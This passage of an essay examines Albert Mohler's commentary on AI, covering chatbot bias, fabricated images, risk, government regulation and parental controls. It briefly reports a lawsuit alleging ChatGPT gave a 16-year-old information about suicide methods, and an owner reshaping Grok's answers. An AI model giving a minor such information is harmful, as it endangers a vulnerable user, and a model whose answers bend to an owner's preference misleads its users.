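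He also noted that some people were quietly saying AI would always have a bias and should just have the right one. "That's a game", he said. In 2025 he reported a clear case. On 8 July, the answer from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was that many experts view gender as a spectrum. By 11 July, after Musk's changes, its answer was that the idea of infinite variations is "subjective fluff" and that science recognises two. In that programme Mohler criticised the liberal bias of chatbots but didn't accuse Musk of playing the game. He presumably thinks the new answer is true. But when a chatbot gives a true answer because its owner prefers it, users have no protection if the owner changes his mind.

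### Fear, fabricated images and acceptable risk

Mohler sounded more alarmed on television that September. *Why the Explosion of Artificial Intelligence Should Have Christians on Guard* (Hallowell, 2023) reported his interview with The 700 Club, the Christian Broadcasting Network's flagship programme. "This is a truly frightening prospect", Mohler said, adding that he didn't say that about everything. He compared AI to "setting something loose in the lab". He said that defending human dignity would fall to Christians in particular, because the rest of the world was losing its ability to argue for it.

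The same report includes two other guests whose views are easy to confuse with Mohler's. Jeff Kinley, an author, worried that people would assume an AI knew more than they did and trust it when it put out a false narrative. Alex McFarland, who defends Christian belief in books and talks, said that technology is "generally amoral" and that what matters is what people do with it.

McFarland and Mohler disagree less than they seem to about the morality of knowledge. Mohler had said on 1 September that the same atomic knowledge could serve good or evil, which is close to McFarland's view. McFarland went on to warn that much of the code behind the internet comes from "the souls and minds of Silicon Valley liberals", and if programmers can put their values into code, the result isn't amoral. The two would still disagree about something like pornography, because Mohler thinks seeing it is already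 a moral act.

Fabricated images are probably the strongest support for Mohler's view. In the 2024 interview with Decision, he said that AI was letting the pornography industry alter pictures so that people appear to do things they never did, and that it could be used to "prove" someone was in a place they had never been. He also feared for religious liberty, because AI makes a surveillance state more threatening. His September argument explains why a correction doesn't fully repair the harm from a fake picture, since a viewer who learns that it is fake has still seen it. A guilty person can now also dismiss a genuine photograph as a fake, a harm he didn't mention.

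Mohler was much calmer when a paediatrician wrote to ask him about the ethics of progress in which people die along the way. The doctor had heard him talk, somewhat light-heartedly, about a driverless car that got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco. Mohler replied, also on 1 September, that the first heart-transplant patient didn't live long and that the theologian Jonathan Edwards died after an early smallpox inoculation. He said that in a fallen world it is "not wrong that it takes time" to learn hard lessons. He added that much of medical ethics concerns informed consent, and that people often understand these things better in hindsight.

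Mohler's answer is sensible, but it applies less well to AI than it first appears. A transplant patient agrees to the operation and bears most of the risk, but a pedestrian hasn't agreed to share the road with an experimental car, nor has a woman agreed to have her face used in a fabricated video. Looking back also helps only if the mistakes are small enough to learn from. Mohler himself mentions consent, which would justify more caution about AI than the rest of his reply suggests.

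### What governments should do

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that ran to about 20,000 words. Two days later, the British government opened a summit on AI at Bletchley Park. On 2 November, Mohler (2023) said the White House was talking about making AI safe and trustworthy while Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was talking about doomsday. He called these "completely incommensurate approaches".

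Sunak's and Biden's concerns about AI overlapped. The Post report that Mohler quoted has Sunak describing a total loss of control as an extreme and unlikely possibility. Biden's order addressed everyday harms such as bias and lost jobs. WORLD's *Biden issues executive order on artificial intelligence* explains that the order also required companies to share data with the government if their AI products posed a risk to national security. Plenty of people at both events worried about both biased hiring programs and a catastrophic loss of control.

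Mohler's more serious objection was that a national policy means little if other countries don't cooperate, and he thought it very unlikely that China would accept any restriction. Ronald Bailey made a secular version of this argument in the libertarian magazine Reason, saying that American rules would slow American companies while foreign competitors caught up. China did attend the summit that week and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration on AI risks, but the declaration was nonbinding, so it doesn't refute Mohler.

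President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Mohler had warned about foreign governments that ignore the rules, but did not mention that the next American government might abandon them.

Mohler didn't say what he wanted instead of the order. On 2 November he didn't choose between Biden's approach and Sunak's, saying that "we may know quite quickly" who was right. He listed both dangers and possible benefits, including early detection of cancer. In 2024 he told Decision that AI would require government action because it threatened governments themselves. He added that no government had shown itself competent to manage it, and that regulation always arrives after the problem has exploded. His argument supports government action but gives no basis for choosing between licences, liability for damage and a ban on certain uses.

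His own denomination had been a little more hopeful. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention's resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* called on civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use AI "with the utmost care and discernment", and asked that human dignity be central to any regulation. The convention's public policy agency, the ERLC (2023), called it the first definitive statement on AI ethics from a national denomination. Such resolutions don't bind individual Southern Baptists, but The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) describes them as a serious indicator of consensus.

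The resolution agrees with Mohler on God's sovereignty and on human beings as image bearers. On technology, it takes a position between his and McFarland's, holding that people design tools with particular values in mind but that human beings alone are responsible for them. It differs from Mohler in tone, rejecting both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection" and urging Christians to shape AI before it changes their churches and communities. Mohler's remark that governments are always catching up suggests that he expected less from such efforts. Neither he nor the resolution proposes a specific law.

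By October 2025 Mohler still called AI "a very real threat", but his attention had moved towards what parents had to worry about now. OpenAI had just introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, after the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April sued the company, saying the program had given their son information about suicide methods. Mohler said he favoured such controls if they were real, but he thought these meant nothing without close parental oversight, because teenagers could bypass them and most would know how to do so better than their parents.

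He was equally doubtful about an AI safety law that California's governor had just signed. If it was truly restrictive, he said, companies might leave the state, and if it wasn't, it was "just public relations". He also thought conflicting state rules couldn't last long. His two alternatives leave out laws like the one California passed, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Companies can comply fairly cheaply, and the law gives regulators information they would otherwise have to take on trust.
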